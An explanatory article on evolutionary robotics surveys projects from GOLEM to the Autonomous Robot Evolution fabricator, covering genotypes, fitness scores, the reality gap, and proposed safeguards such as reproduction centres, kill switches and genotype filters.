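# Safeguards for robots that reproduce and evolve

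## How robots are bred, and where a safeguard can act

Evolutionary robotics designs robots through repeated copying, variation and selection instead of by hand. A program holds a population of robot designs, scores each one on a task, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats the process with the copies. The field took shape in the 1990s. According to Eiben's *Real-World Robot Evolution* (2021), a critical survey by one of the idea's main proponents, the great majority of the field's publications are about evolving control software for a fixed body in simulation. A few projects also evolve the body and build the offspring with 3D printers and robot arms, sometimes without human assembly.

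Robots that build new robots no person designed raise the question of how to control them. The usual proposal is to confine reproduction to one facility that people can shut down. Most safeguards of this kind have been proposed but not built. Evolution has exploited flaws in simulators, scores and tests, but mostly in software, where such failures do little harm.

### Genotypes, bodies and scores

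An evolving robot starts as a genotype, the digital specification from which a factory or a simulator makes it. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) compare the genotype to both a specification sheet and DNA. The phenotype is the resulting robot, including its body and behaviour, whether built or simulated. Engineers separate its morphology, or body plan (how many limbs it has, where the joints are and which way they bend), from its controller, the software or circuit that drives the body.

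Genotypes vary a good deal in form. In *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots*, de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) of the University of Oslo evolve simulated walkers from three kinds of module: a head, a rigid block and a motorised joint. Their genotype is a tree that lists which module attaches where, with two numbers for each joint that set the size and timing of its swing. A reader could sketch the robot from this tree. In *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evolve hand-like machines that grasp and turn objects. Their genotype is a list of 32 numbers, which a trained neural network expands into a body one part at a time, and nobody could sketch the robot by reading them. This genotype doesn't include the controller, so each new body learns one from scratch.

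Mutation and recombination make new genotypes from old ones. Mutation randomly changes one parent's genotype, while recombination mixes the genotypes of two parents. In the Oslo walkers, mutation can add or remove up to three modules anywhere in the tree, slightly change a joint's swing, or switch the left and right limbs between moving together and moving alternately.

The fitness function is the automatic score that decides which designs become parents. For a legged robot, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) suggests the distance it walks before it falls. Anything this score leaves out, such as noise, wear or danger to bystanders, affects which designs become parents only if it also affects that distance.

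### One generation, step by step

Suppose a laboratory has ten small walking robots, each with its genotype on file, and wants faster ones. It runs every robot on the same track for 30 seconds and measures the distance covered. Most cover less than a metre, but one reaches 1.4 metres and another 1.9, and those two become the parents. A program then writes ten new genotypes. It takes some sections of each genotype from one parent and the rest from the other, perhaps combining the front legs of the faster robot with the rear legs and gait of the slower. It then makes one or two random changes, such as a longer shin or a missing joint. This step involves only editing files and takes a moment.

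Building takes much longer. Eiben and colleagues describe a mixed process, because no 3D printer could make a complete working robot when they wrote. Printers make the custom body parts, and industrial arms combine them with ready-made processors, batteries, sensors and motors kept in stock. Once the controller is loaded onto the processor, the robot can start to move.

A newborn robot may move badly because random mixing does not guarantee that its inherited controller suits its inherited body. The body may, for instance, have a motor that the controller has no signal for. Eiben therefore wants every newborn robot to go through an infancy, in which a learning program tunes the controller while the body stays the same. A test at the end determines its fitness score. In the laboratory of ten, the new robots might then replace all the old ones, or the best ten of all twenty might go forward,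 and the round begins again.

Published experiments run the same cycle with more robots. De Bruin and colleagues keep a population of 200 and produce 200 offspring in each generation. Each parent is the winner of a tournament among 20 candidates, so a robot can breed without being the best in the population. Each offspring has one parent, and variation comes only from mutation. The score is the distance a robot moves over rough ground in 30 simulated seconds. In half of the experimental settings, every newborn also gets 30 trials to improve its controller. With that learning period, keeping the best 200 robots from the parents and offspring combined gave a slightly higher top score after 166 generations than replacing all the parents (12.8 against 11.8), but it left the robots more alike.

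### Evolving in software and evolving in hardware

Those 166 generations contain some 33,000 robots. A simulator can supply that many, but a single facility would need 45 years to build them at Eiben's back-of-the-envelope estimate of about 12 hours per robot. Trying out a new controller in an existing body takes him about a minute, which is why he regards learning as optional in a simulator but indispensable in hardware.

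Most researchers therefore run the whole process in simulation. Some, such as de Bruin and colleagues, stop there and leave construction to future work. Guo and colleagues evolve manipulators in software, discard any design whose motors do not fit inside its body, and then print, assemble and test the best. Their best manipulator for turning objects rotated them at 3.66 radians per second in simulation, but once built it averaged 1.39 on a varied set of unfamiliar objects. Such a drop in performance between simulation and the real world is called the reality gap. The built robot was still almost twice as fast as the best earlier design of its kind.

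A few projects have physically built and tested every generation of robots. In one, from the University of Cambridge and ETH Zurich, a robot arm built each robot by gluing together a few cubes, and an external computer controlled it. This approach limits robots to simple bodies, and Guo and colleagues still consider evolution without simulation prohibitively expensive for anything much more complex. Its advantage is that robots are scored on how they perform under real physics. Eiben observes that runaway evolution inside a computer can fill the memory or crash the machine, but that it could do far worse in the physical world.

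### Breeding, open-ended evolution and copying

Lehman and colleagues compare the most common form of artificial evolution to horse breeding. Breeders choose which horses mate to make the stock faster or smaller, and in artificial evolution a fitness function replaces the breeder's judgement. In *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, Nitschke and Eiben call the robotic version "robot breeding". The user drives the process and can end it once a good enough design appears. For a robot meant to inspect rain forests, Eiben imagines people supervising the evolution of candidates in a mock-up garden. An ordinary factory would then mass-produce the winning design, and the robots sent into the forest would not reproduce.

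Open-ended evolution has no fixed target. Digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, compete for processor time and memory, and those that survive and reproduce spread. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI systems, between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios.

Real proposals can fall between the two. Eiben sorts evolving robot systems by whether people take part in selection and whether they take part in reproduction. His example of a system with people in neither is a robot colony preparing another planet for settlement. The environment there would eliminate robots that cannot cope, while a built-in preference for partners that work well would keep the population useful. People would have written that preference but would not be there to revise it. People could also stop choosing the parents but still control reproduction through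 the only machine that makes offspring, and much of the case for a central facility rests on that possibility.

*Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) reserves "self-replication" for making exact copies and "self-reproduction" for copying in which variation can arise and pass to the next generation, a requirement it traces to the mathematician John von Neumann. *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication* (Sipper, 1998) makes much the same distinction but concedes that most researchers treated the words as synonyms. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019), which is about safety, uses "self-replication" for both and specifies whether the copying involves evolution.

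The broad sense suits the subject because exact copying alone can produce too many machines. If a machine and all its copies each make one copy per cycle, there are 1,024 machines after ten cycles. Exact copying produces nothing new, though. In 2005, robots made of cubes called Molecubes built replicas of themselves, but Eiben and colleagues decline to call the system evolutionary because it had no genetic encoding and every replica was a clone. The capacity for heritable change is not enough for evolution either. Sayama and Nehaniv note that von Neumann's theoretical self-reproducer had this capacity but no source of variation. They say Darwinian evolution requires heredity, variation, differences in fitness that depend partly on inherited traits, finite lifetimes, and limited space and resources. A safeguard that reliably removed heritable variation would stop evolution, but the robots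 could still copy themselves.

### Second order engineering

Someone who designs a robot by hand decides details such as where the legs go. Someone who evolves a robot influences those details indirectly, by deciding how a genotype describes a body, which mutations can occur, how the robots are tested and what counts toward their score. Eiben and colleagues call this second order engineering, in which people construct an evolutionary system and that system constructs the robot.

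Evolution can produce features that no designer asked for and the score does not reward. The best object-turner that Guo and colleagues evolved had two working appendages and a short stub that contributed nothing. The score measured how fast the object turned, and the stub evidently did not lower the score enough to matter. De Bruin and colleagues had a more troublesome result in preliminary runs without a size limit, where the robots kept growing even though the score rewarded only distance. They suspect that adding a module disturbs a working robot less than other mutations do. They capped the robots at 20 modules to keep them feasible to build, and the program tries another mutation whenever one exceeds the cap.

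The cap on genotype size applied to every robot in the experiment, because no larger genotype could enter the population. A fitness function, by contrast, only makes some designs more likely than others, and only with respect to what it measures. Second order engineers therefore have firm control over what they can write into the encoding or the construction process, but much weaker control over the rest.

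People who breed robots can only partly predict how the robots will evolve. Lehman and colleagues cite a known result in computer science that, for many programs, nobody can determine the outcome without running them. Eiben and colleagues also think it is not yet possible to predict in detail how robots will evolve in the real world, though they point out that weather forecasts and epidemic models are useful without being exact.

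### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard can first act when a robot's genotype exists but the robot has not been built. The genotype is a file, so a program can inspect it and delete it. Eiben and colleagues propose a safety test at this point. Working systems already filter genotypes, though they do so to avoid waste. Eiben describes filters that reject bodies the factory cannot assemble, or robots with no battery or motors. Extending such a filter to safety is difficult because a robot's behaviour depends on its body, controller and surroundings together. A program can detect overlapping parts from the file, but much of the robot's behaviour will show only when it runs.

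The next point where a safeguard can act is construction. If every new robot must come from a single reproduction centre, whoever runs the centre can count the robots, limit daily output, or halt reproduction with a kill switch. Halting reproduction does not shut down robots already at work. In the centralised design that Ellery and Eiben discuss, earlier generations carry on.

A newborn robot can be tested before it leaves the facility. In Eiben's scheme, a robot cannot reproduce during infancy and is removed from the system if it fails the final test. That test measures performance. Eiben and colleagues would also screen for harmful traits and check that any goals or values the designers built in have survived mutation. Such tests also act as selection criteria, since only robots that pass can become parents. Any trait that helps robots pass will spread, even if the examiners did not mean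 to test for it.

Once robots are at work, people can monitor them more easily than animals, because engineers can log the robots' sensor readings, messages and internal states. But Eiben and colleagues consider a population that stops sharing its data one of the more realistic ways for control to fail. They suggest a compulsory recorder in every robot, like the flight recorder in an aircraft. A recorder can help people monitor the robots or investigate a failure afterwards, but it does not stop a robot by itself.

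Finally, robots need parts and energy. Eiben and colleagues mention that people could control the supply of an ingredient robots cannot do without, as a precaution against reproduction outside the official centre. A similar dependence already exists, though nobody designed it as a safeguard. Printers cannot yet make good motors, batteries and processors, so any robot factory needs deliveries of them, which people can withhold. Progress in printing would weaken this dependence, and Nitschke and Eiben expect automated production of whole robots, including motors and processors, within about a decade.

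## Robots built from evolved designs since 2000

In 2000 a 3D printer at Brandeis University produced three robot bodies that a computer program had evolved, and a person snapped in the motors. Lipson and Pollack wrote in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000) that they believed nobody had connected artificial evolution to an automatic construction system before. They named their program GOLEM, for Genetically Organized Lifelike Electro Mechanics.

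A GOLEM genotype is a string of numbers describing plastic bars, the points where they join, and a small neural network. Some bars are actuators, which lengthen and shorten with the output of a neuron. The population started as 200 empty machines with no bars and no neurons. Mutations could stretch a bar, split it in two, add a neuron or attach one to a bar. The score was the distance the machine's centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its network. Several tens of generations usually passed before anything moved, because a neuron with a varying output first had to be connected to an actuator. A run lasted 300 to 600 generations, or roughly 100,000 simulated trials.

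Lipson and Pollack then picked three successful designs to build. Each body came out of the printer in one piece, joints included, after 12 to 22 hours. All three robots moved as they had in simulation, but two of them covered far less ground. A tetrahedral robot travelled 38.4 cm on the floor, compared with 38.5 cm in simulation. An arrow-shaped robot travelled 22.5 cm, compared with 59.6 cm, and one that pushed itself along travelled 23.4 cm, compared with 85.1 cm. The floor distances are corrected for the smaller size of the printed robots. The limbs slipped, which the simulator's friction model had not allowed for. The robot that travelled the shortest distance in simulation travelled the farthest on the floor, so a program that scored the robots on the floor would have chosen a different parent.

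When Lipson and Pollack ran GOLEM on 16 processors at once, the population leaned towards simple machines, although the score did not reward simplicity. Simple machines finished their trials sooner and so reproduced sooner. Waiting for every machine in a generation to finish before any reproduced would have removed this advantage.

No measurements from the built robots went back into the evolving population, and the robots had no sensors to help them react to their surroundings. Lipson and Pollack still described the program and the printer together as "a primitive replicating robot", but thought there were "many, many further steps before this technology could become dangerous". They wanted the performance of real robots to feed back into evolution eventually, which would be one of those steps.

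### Copying without variation

Lipson's next laboratory, at Cornell University, studied replication separately from evolution. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) presented the laboratory's Molecubes. Each is a cube about 10 cm across, cut along a diagonal so that one half can swivel against the other. It has electromagnets on its faces and carries the complete program for replication.

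The robot described in Cornell's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), is a stack of four cubes. To copy itself, it first bends over and sets its top cube on the table. The remaining three cubes then fetch new ones from "feeding stations" and add them to the copy. A robot cannot reach over another of its own height, so the unfinished copy has to help by standing up. The whole process took two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*.

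The program in the cubes specified a fixed series of movements, and the copy carried the same program as the original. The Cornell group later used evolution to find new self-copying designs. *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (Zyga, 2007) describes a two-stage search, limited to flat robots because three-dimensional ones were too difficult. A genetic algorithm first searched for a body shape that could pick up modules and drop them in the right places, and then for a sequence of actions that would complete the copy. It found three designs, which, like the cubes, made only exact copies of themselves.

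Lipson argues that self-replication is a matter of degree and depends on the surroundings. Rabbits replicate well in a forest, badly in a desert and not at all in deep space. Molecubes could copy themselves only on a table that supplied power through its surface, and only while people put out finished cubes, complete with motors and electronics. Zykov has suggested packing the spare room of a spacecraft with Molecubes and one or two assembled robots, so that an evolutionary program on board could design a body for any unforeseen problem and the robots could build it. The number of cubes packed would still limit the number of robots, but nobody would be there to hand out the cubes.

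### Selecting among physical robots

John Long, who studies how fish move, evolved physical robots called Tadros to test the idea that backbones evolved because a stiffer body swims better. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, describes Tadro as a robot tadpole with a flapping tail and a single light sensor that controls its turning. The genotype had two numbers, the length of the tail and how strongly its material resists bending, and everything else about the robot stayed the same.

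Tadros swam in a water tank towards a lamp, which represented food, and circled it. Robots scored higher for reaching the lamp quickly, circling it closely, swimming fast and wobbling little. Long's team selected the better tails, recombined and mutated the numbers describing them, and made the next tails by hand from cylinders of gelatine joined with flexible glue. They did this for ten generations of three robots. The results supported the idea that a stiffer tail gives more thrust and a higher steady speed, but did not establish which ecological conditions would favour the evolution of vertebrae.

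Accounts of the Tadro experiment differ a little. Winfield describes three robots competing, while Eiben and colleagues record only one physical robot at a time. Both could be right if the team tested the three tails in turn. Eiben and colleagues also list Tadro among the robots without sensors, which conflicts with Winfield's description of a robot that steered by light.

Jelisavcic, De Carlo and colleagues (2017) report in *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* that making a generation by hand took weeks and that they could run only a few short experiments. Such robots pose no risk of runaway reproduction, because a person has to make each offspring, including casting its tail in gelatine.

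In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015) automated construction with the Cambridge and Zurich system, in which a robot arm glues cubes together. Each robot's genotype is a set of assembly instructions made up of one to five genes. Each gene specifies how the arm turns the unfinished robot, which cube it picks up and where it glues that cube. Some cubes are plain wood. Others contain a motor, a battery and a small controller, and their genes also set the size and timing of the motor's swing.

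After assembly, the arm carried the robot to a test area, where an overhead camera measured how far it moved in a few seconds. A computer used the resulting speeds to choose parents, then mutated and recombined their genotypes. Brodbeck and colleagues ran this process five times, each time with ten generations of ten robots, for a total of 500 designs. About 96% of the construction attempts worked, and a failed one scored zero. The average speed of the three best robots rose in every run, with the largest gain on soft foam, from 2.8 to 6.7 cm per second. The measurements were noisy, so even designs that went through to the next generation unchanged could score differently the second time.

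Before the arm built a robot, a program checked its genotype and rejected designs that had no motor, weighed too much, would fall over at some stage of assembly or had a motor about to hit another cube. It rejected about 19% of mutants from valid one-gene designs and 55% of those from three-gene designs. Brodbeck and colleagues added this step because evolution "could come up with creative solutions exploiting such loopholes" in the encoding, which would have caused more failed builds.

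The arm limited evolution even more. It could hold only 550 grams and work only within a space of 30 cm in each direction, and in the first four runs one type of body took over the population. In the fifth run the researchers switched off the checks for stability and collisions, while a person steadied the robots during assembly and disabled any motor likely to cause damage. Bodies became more varied, and the best robots reached 7.2 cm per second, the highest speed of any run. But this run also began with successful designs from earlier ones and had more mutations that added or removed cubes, so it cannot isolate the effect of the arm. To isolate that effect better, Brodbeck and colleagues generated 1.25 million random genotypes and calculated which bodies the arm could build. The effective number of body types was 8.9 with all the construction limits, 23.2 without the stability limit and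 35.6 with no limits. A better arm would therefore let evolution reach more types of body without any change to the score.

The Cambridge system built and tested robots automatically, one at a time, but it could not have run unattended because someone had to take each robot apart afterwards and clean the glue off the cubes. The genotypes stayed on a desktop computer, and the robots had no sensors.

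### Two parents and one child

In the Robot Baby Project at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, robots started the reproduction process and people completed it. Jelisavcic and colleagues designed two parents by hand, a blue "spider" and a green "gecko". Each genotype was a tree listing the robot's parts: a core with the computer and battery, plastic bricks, and hinges with motors. The genotype also included the colours, so anyone could see which parent each piece of the child came from.

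The parents began with random controllers and had to learn to walk. An overhead camera tracked them through 30 trials, which took 20 to 30 minutes. They learned to cross the arena, but performed significantly worse than in simulation. On average, one and a half motors broke in each run. They then had to reach two red lights in a corner. When a robot's light sensor passed 85% of its maximum reading, the robot started broadcasting that it was ready to mate. After exchanging messages, the two robots sent their genotypes to a server, which swapped random branches between the two trees and could add mutations. The team then printed the parts and assembled the child. Each robot took about a day to make.

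The experiment ended with that one child. Robots had to reach the lights to breed, but there were only two, so each accepted the other by default. Robots did not pass on what they had learned about walking to their offspring. Jelisavcic and colleagues did not set out to evolve a population in hardware, but they ran a version in simulation, where the robots quickly became better at moving over 100 births. They estimated that with more printers and parts made in advance, a laboratory could build six robots a day and about 100 in a month, with no more than 40 in the arena at once.

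This was also the only one of the five projects whose designers considered safety when choosing how robots would be built. Jelisavcic and colleagues expected that future robots might reproduce without people. They argued against self-assembly and against robotic versions of eggs or pregnancy, and gave their system a single production centre so that a "kill switch" could stop reproduction. In the experiment, the production centre was a 3D printer and people who assembled the parts, so reproduction would have stopped when those people stopped working, even without a switch. A wooden border kept the robots inside the arena.

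### Replication, variation and selection compared

The limits in the last column of the table came mostly from what researchers could build and afford.

| System | Self-replication in hardware | Heritable variation in hardware | Selection in hardware | What kept it contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOLEM | No, a printer made the bodies | No, only in simulation | No, only in simulation | Motors fitted by hand, no sensors, no feedback from built robots |
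| Molecubes | Yes | No, exact copies only | No | People supplied the cubes and the powered table |
| Tadro | No, people made the tails | Yes, in the tail | Yes | Handmade tails, three robots per generation |
| Cambridge system | No, a robot arm built them | Yes, in body and motor settings | Yes | One robot at a time, taken apart by hand, no sensors |
| Robot Baby Project | No, people built the child | Yes, in one child | No, only one possible partner | Hand assembly, a single birth |

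No system had all three. But robots can evolve without copying themselves if something else builds the offspring, as the Cambridge arm shows. An automated factory could supply the missing capability even if no robot in the population could build another.

### Evolved bodies in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to automate parts of this process. Vujovic, Rosendo and colleagues, including Brodbeck and Iida, evolved the legs of real robots and let them "grow" to imitate development in animals. *1D Printing of Recyclable Robots* (2017) describes a system that evolves a sequence of folds and then automatically makes a ready-to-use robot from a prefabricated strip, without a person having to snap in motors. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project combined printed bodies with assembly by a robot arm. Nitschke and Eiben nevertheless concluded that, as of 2022, real robots did not seem able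 to reproduce and evolve.

Recent projects that build their robots may still evolve the designs in simulation first, as GOLEM did. Guo and colleagues took this approach with their hand-like manipulators, and their best object-turner lost about 62% of its simulated speed when built. GOLEM's arrow-shaped robot had lost the same share of its performance 26 years earlier. The reality gap persists, but the tasks are too different to show whether it has narrowed.

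*ECo-MoE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) evolves much more elaborate bodies in simulation. It comes from the laboratory of Sam Kriegman, who also helped create living robots from frog cells. The simulated robots have a jointed skeleton inside soft tissue, laid out on a 64 by 64 by 64 grid. Each genotype is a list of 512 numbers, which a neural network turns into a body. All the robots share one controller made of four smaller networks, and the genotype determines how much each network contributes to a movement.

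Dividing the controller this way helped evolution on ground with potholes and in a task that required an upright posture, but made no significant difference on flat ground. When only distance on flat ground was rewarded, the population evolved into "snakes", which are fast and easy to control. To get robots that held themselves up, the researchers had to penalise bodies that sank too close to the floor. Wang and colleagues write that earlier work usually simplified bodies so much that they had little or no relevance to real robots or animals. Their own designs are more like animals, but a soft body with bones inside is much harder to manufacture than a few cubes glued together.

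Simulation remains attractive partly because each new body usually has to learn to move from scratch. In a simulator this uses computing time, while in the Robot Baby Project it also used up motors. Some newer methods also differentiate through a mathematical model of the robot's movement to calculate how a slight change to the body would affect its performance. A physical trial measures how far the robot went, but does not by itself supply that derivative. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than a hundred recent studies, reviews these methods.

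## The Autonomous Robot Evolution project

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project (ARE) tried to combine the speed of simulation with the realism of physical trials. It evolved robots in simulation, built some of them with an automatic fabricator and used their real performance to choose the next parents. Unlike the glued cubes from Cambridge, ARE's robots had sensors, onboard computers and custom-printed bodies.

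The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funding body, financed the project for four years. The project's leaders were Andy Tyrrell and Jon Timmis at the University of York, Emma Hart at Edinburgh Napier University, Alan Winfield at the University of the West of England in Bristol, and Eiben in Amsterdam. According to VU Magazine (2018), a lack of money had kept Eiben from following up on the robot baby. Winfield described the kick-off meeting in York in *Autonomous robot evolution* (Robohub, July 2018), but Communications of the ACM dates the launch to the end of that year.

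The team wanted robots for places that engineers know too little about to design for. A project description called *robots creating robots* gives the inside of a nuclear reactor and the surface of an unknown planet as examples. Engineers cannot tell in advance how large a robot for such a place should be, or whether it needs wheels, legs or grippers. Winfield planned to test the robots in a mock nuclear plant and wrote that "we have no idea what the robots we breed will look like".

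In Digital Trends' *self replicating robots in space*, Winfield says he means "breeding" robots literally. The long-term vision on the University of York's project page extends beyond breeding to ecosystems of robots that live and work for long periods without direct human oversight.

### The Triangle of Life

ARE follows a scheme called the Triangle of Life, which Eiben, Winfield, Timmis, Tyrrell and others published in 2013. The triangle's three sides represent stages in a robot's life. The first begins at conception, when a new genotype is ready, and ends when the body is finished. In the second, infancy, the robot learns to use its body. In the third, mature life, it works and may become a parent.

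EvoSphere, Eiben's design for a facility to house this cycle, has a separate place for each stage: a birth clinic, a nursery and an arena. ARE's engineers later called the birth clinic the Robot Fabricator and the nursery the Training Facility. Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues explain in *Bootstrapping Artificial Evolution to Design Robots for Autonomous Fabrication* (2020) that a robot that performs well enough in training counts as a fertile adult. It then enters the arena, which represents the world where it must survive and do its tasks. Robots in the arena supply genotypes but cannot build anything, so the fabricator is what safety proposals call a reproduction centre.

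### From genotype to working robot

In Winfield's 2018 plan, the birth clinic would place ready-made parts inside a printer and print hot plastic over them. The fabricator the team built prints the plastic first and then attaches the parts. In *Hardware Design for Autonomous Robot Evolution*, Hale, Angus and colleagues call the printed body the skeleton and the ready-made parts organs. Each skeleton fits only one robot, but later robots can reuse the organs.

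Every robot has one head organ, which contains a battery, a Raspberry Pi computer and eight sockets. The other organs are wheels, motorised joints, sensors and castors. A sensor organ measures the distance to the nearest object and detects an infrared beacon. A castor is a free-rolling ball with no electronics.

The genotype is a small network of mathematical functions. A program divides the space around the head into a grid of 13 by 13 by 13 cells and gives the network the position of each cell. The network's outputs determine whether the cell contains plastic, whether a wheel, joint, sensor or castor belongs there, and the angle of that organ. The program discards loose pieces of plastic and places one organ wherever an organ region meets the surface of the skeleton.

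*Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) describes how the fabricator turns this design into a robot. A 3D printer makes the skeleton, including a base for the head and a mount for each organ. While the skeleton is still stuck to the printer, a robot arm inserts the head, which locks into place with sprung clips. The arm then uses the head as a handle to pull the skeleton off the printer and set it on an assembly stand. It pushes each organ onto its mount, draws a coiled cable out of the organ and plugs the cable into the head. The cables are ordinary headphone cables, whose round plugs fit at any angle. Finally, the robot receives its controller wirelessly and is ready to run.

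The arm took over these steps gradually. In a demonstration that Winfield (2019) describes, it inserted organs and connected cables, but a person moved the skeleton to the assembly area and added the wheels. Hale and colleagues found that pulling a skeleton off the printer by hand often took considerable force, so the clips that hold the head had to be strong enough for the arm to do it. By 2023, according to Angus and colleagues, the fabricator carried out the whole process.

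Limbs with several joints were harder to assemble. Every clip wobbles a little, and the errors add up along the limb until the assembly arm can no longer find the right spot. Hale and colleagues proposed building each limb on a separate stand, starting from the tip, and attaching it to the body last. They demonstrated the method on a hand-designed limb with a single joint.

### Build times and failures

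Printing took most of the time. Each skeleton took an average of 4 hours and 3 minutes to print, and the printer then had to cool for about 25 minutes before the arm could remove the skeleton. Attaching the organs took only 3 to 6 minutes. The team expected one fabricator, running during working hours, to make about ten robots a week. At that rate, 100 robots would take ten weeks and 1,000 would take 23 months.

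The arm had no camera or other feedback and picked up each part from a fixed position. The team tallied 20 assemblies, of which 11 succeeded. Four failed because the gripper could not grasp its part, usually because a person had put the part in slightly the wrong place. Three failed because a cable did not connect properly, one failed at the stand that holds the robot, and one failed because a message between the computer and the gripper was lost. The Cambridge arm had succeeded far more often, but it only had to glue cubes together. One failed step could also spoil later ones, so the team concluded that a person would have to watch the fabricator for the near future.

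Robots must also be taken apart before later ones can reuse their organs. Moreno and Faiña (2021), in *EMERGE Modular Robot*, which describes a rival system of magnetic modules, point out that the way ARE's organs latch into the skeleton leaves little room for automatic disassembly. The skeleton itself cannot be reused.

A machine that makes about two robots a day from parts that people load could not have produced a runaway population. But the team did not choose these limits as safeguards, and it was trying to remove most of them. It estimated that two fabricators with extra printers could make 12 robots a day.

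### Filtering out robots that cannot be built

Buchanan and colleagues screen each design before the fabricator starts, to avoid wasting hours on a robot that cannot be built. Their program checks that organs do not overlap, that their mounts do not point downwards, and that the gripper has a clear path to each organ. A downward mount would need extra plastic to support it during printing, which would then get in the arm's way. If an organ fails a check, the program removes it and keeps the rest of the robot.

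Angus and colleagues call this method repair and compare it with filtering, in which a design that cannot be built gets the lowest possible score and leaves no offspring. Filtering discarded a large share of the designs, which kept cutting off family lines, and the few lines that survived took over the population. Repair preserved more variety but made mutations less predictable, because a small change to the genotype could alter the finished body a great deal or not at all. This made it hard to evolve small improvements to a robot that was already good.

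These rules check only whether the fabricator can make a robot, but anyone designing a safety filter would face the same choice between rejecting a design and repairing it. Rejecting every suspect design could leave a population with little variety. Repairing the body would not change the genotype, so offspring would still inherit the instructions for the removed part, and a mutation elsewhere could bring the part back.

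A filter can also favour some designs by accident. Hale and colleagues ran a search that should have used all the organs equally, but it produced few wheels. The clip on the wheel organ stood at right angles to the wheel, so the wheel often collided with the skeleton, and the program deleted wheels that did. After the engineers moved the clip in line with the wheel, the search produced more wheels.

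The fabricator had a similar effect on the skeletons. The base for the head left a margin only about 75 mm wide around it in the printer, and the underside of every robot had to be flat. The program also gave each skeleton a ring of plastic around the head so that organs would always have somewhere to attach. Under these constraints, evolution mostly produced flat, ring-shaped robots.

Electrical power also limited the robots' design. When several motors start at once, the voltage can drop so far that a robot's computers reset in the middle of a test. The engineers could give a robot more motors by reducing the current to each, which made each motor weaker, but they still allowed no more than two joints in a limb. Angus and colleagues present their paper as lessons from these problems and say that it does not describe a successful system for others to copy.

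Some of the robots they built relied on peculiarities of the test arena. One had two wheels on one side and four castors on the other, and it drove straight because the castors caught in the gaps between the floor tiles. Another worked best leaning left, and if it tipped right, hitting the gaps tipped it back. Both would probably behave differently on a smooth floor. A third robot had a plastic wedge that pushed it around the corners of obstacles, so it did not need to sense them. Angus and colleagues count the wedge as a useful adaptation, but it is useful only if the obstacles can withstand being pushed.

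### Learning before scoring

ARE's robots learn before they are scored because an inherited controller may not suit a new body. The learning method has to work for any body shape that evolution produces. *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots* (2020) describes one such method, which lets a modular robot of any shape learn to walk towards a target and follow it if it moves.

Buchanan and colleagues measured in simulation how much difference the length of the infancy makes. They took populations of 100 varied bodies and gave each body up to 1,000 one-minute trials to learn to reach a beacon. In an empty arena, a median of seven bodies succeeded, compared with one after only 100 trials. An early test would therefore have rejected most of the bodies that could learn the task. On a physical robot, though, 1,000 trials would take nearly 17 hours, not counting recharging.

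The team later built six robots that had scored almost equally in simulation, each visiting 14 to 18 of the 64 tiles on the arena floor. On the real floor, the robots with legs did better on average than those with wheels, which got stuck on the edges of tiles. The team then tried 100 slightly different controllers on each robot. All six improved, and the wheeled robots seemed to improve most. Selection would probably have favoured legs if it came before learning and wheels if it came after.

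Mertan and Cheney (2025), at the University of Vermont and outside ARE, studied this problem on a much larger scale in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*. They simulated two-dimensional soft robots on a three-by-three grid, where each square can be empty, soft, rigid, or one of two kinds of muscle. The grid allows 1,305,840 workable bodies, and they trained a controller for each one to estimate how well that body could move at its best.

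Mertan and Cheney then tested three evolutionary algorithms that changed body and controller together, running each one 100 times for 10,000 generations. They counted a result as near-optimal if it fell in the top 30% of the range of scores, a definition they describe as generous.

| Algorithm | How it protects variety | Runs that found a near-optimal body | Runs that ended one mutation away from a better body |
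|---|---|---|---|
| Age-fitness Pareto optimisation | Newer designs do not have to beat older, better-trained ones | 17 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| MAP-Elites | Keeps the best robot of each body type | 22 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Morphological innovation protection | Shields robots whose bodies have just changed | 13 of 100 | 57 of 100 |

Inherited controllers caused the trouble. When a mutation changed a robot's body, the robot kept a controller tuned to its parent's body and usually moved worse than it could have with practice, so the algorithms discarded it. Good bodies also differed in how fast they learned, and their ranking early in training was unrelated to their final ranking. To check this explanation, Mertan and Cheney evolved bodies alone and scored each one by its estimated best performance. This search did significantly better and consistently found near-optimal bodies, with half the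 population and a tenth of the generations.

The obvious remedy is to train every new body fully before scoring it, but Mertan and Cheney also found an advantage in evolving body and controller together. For each of the five best bodies, the best known controller came from joint evolution. When they trained controllers from scratch on the finished bodies, they estimated the chance of matching that controller at below 1% for two of the five. A controller that has worked in a series of different bodies may avoid dead ends that trap one trained in a single body. They acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because joint evolution had many more runs in which to find a good controller.

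These figures come from tiny simulated robots and cannot be applied to ARE. The problem, however, exists in any system that changes robot bodies and scores them early. Mertan and Cheney think it explains why Eiben and Hart argued in 2020 that robots which evolve also need to learn. It also affects safety tests, since a newly built robot that can barely move may pass a test it would fail after a few hours of practice.

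### Physical and simulated parents

The ARE project planned to run a physical and a simulated population side by side. Both would use the same kind of genotype, so a robot could move between them as a file. The University of York describes a program called the Ecosystem Manager that would control the exchange. A new robot could have two physical parents, two simulated ones or one of each, and either the fabricator or the simulator could produce it. People would specify the goals, and the program could run by itself or under their direction. Measurements from real robots would help correct the simulator.

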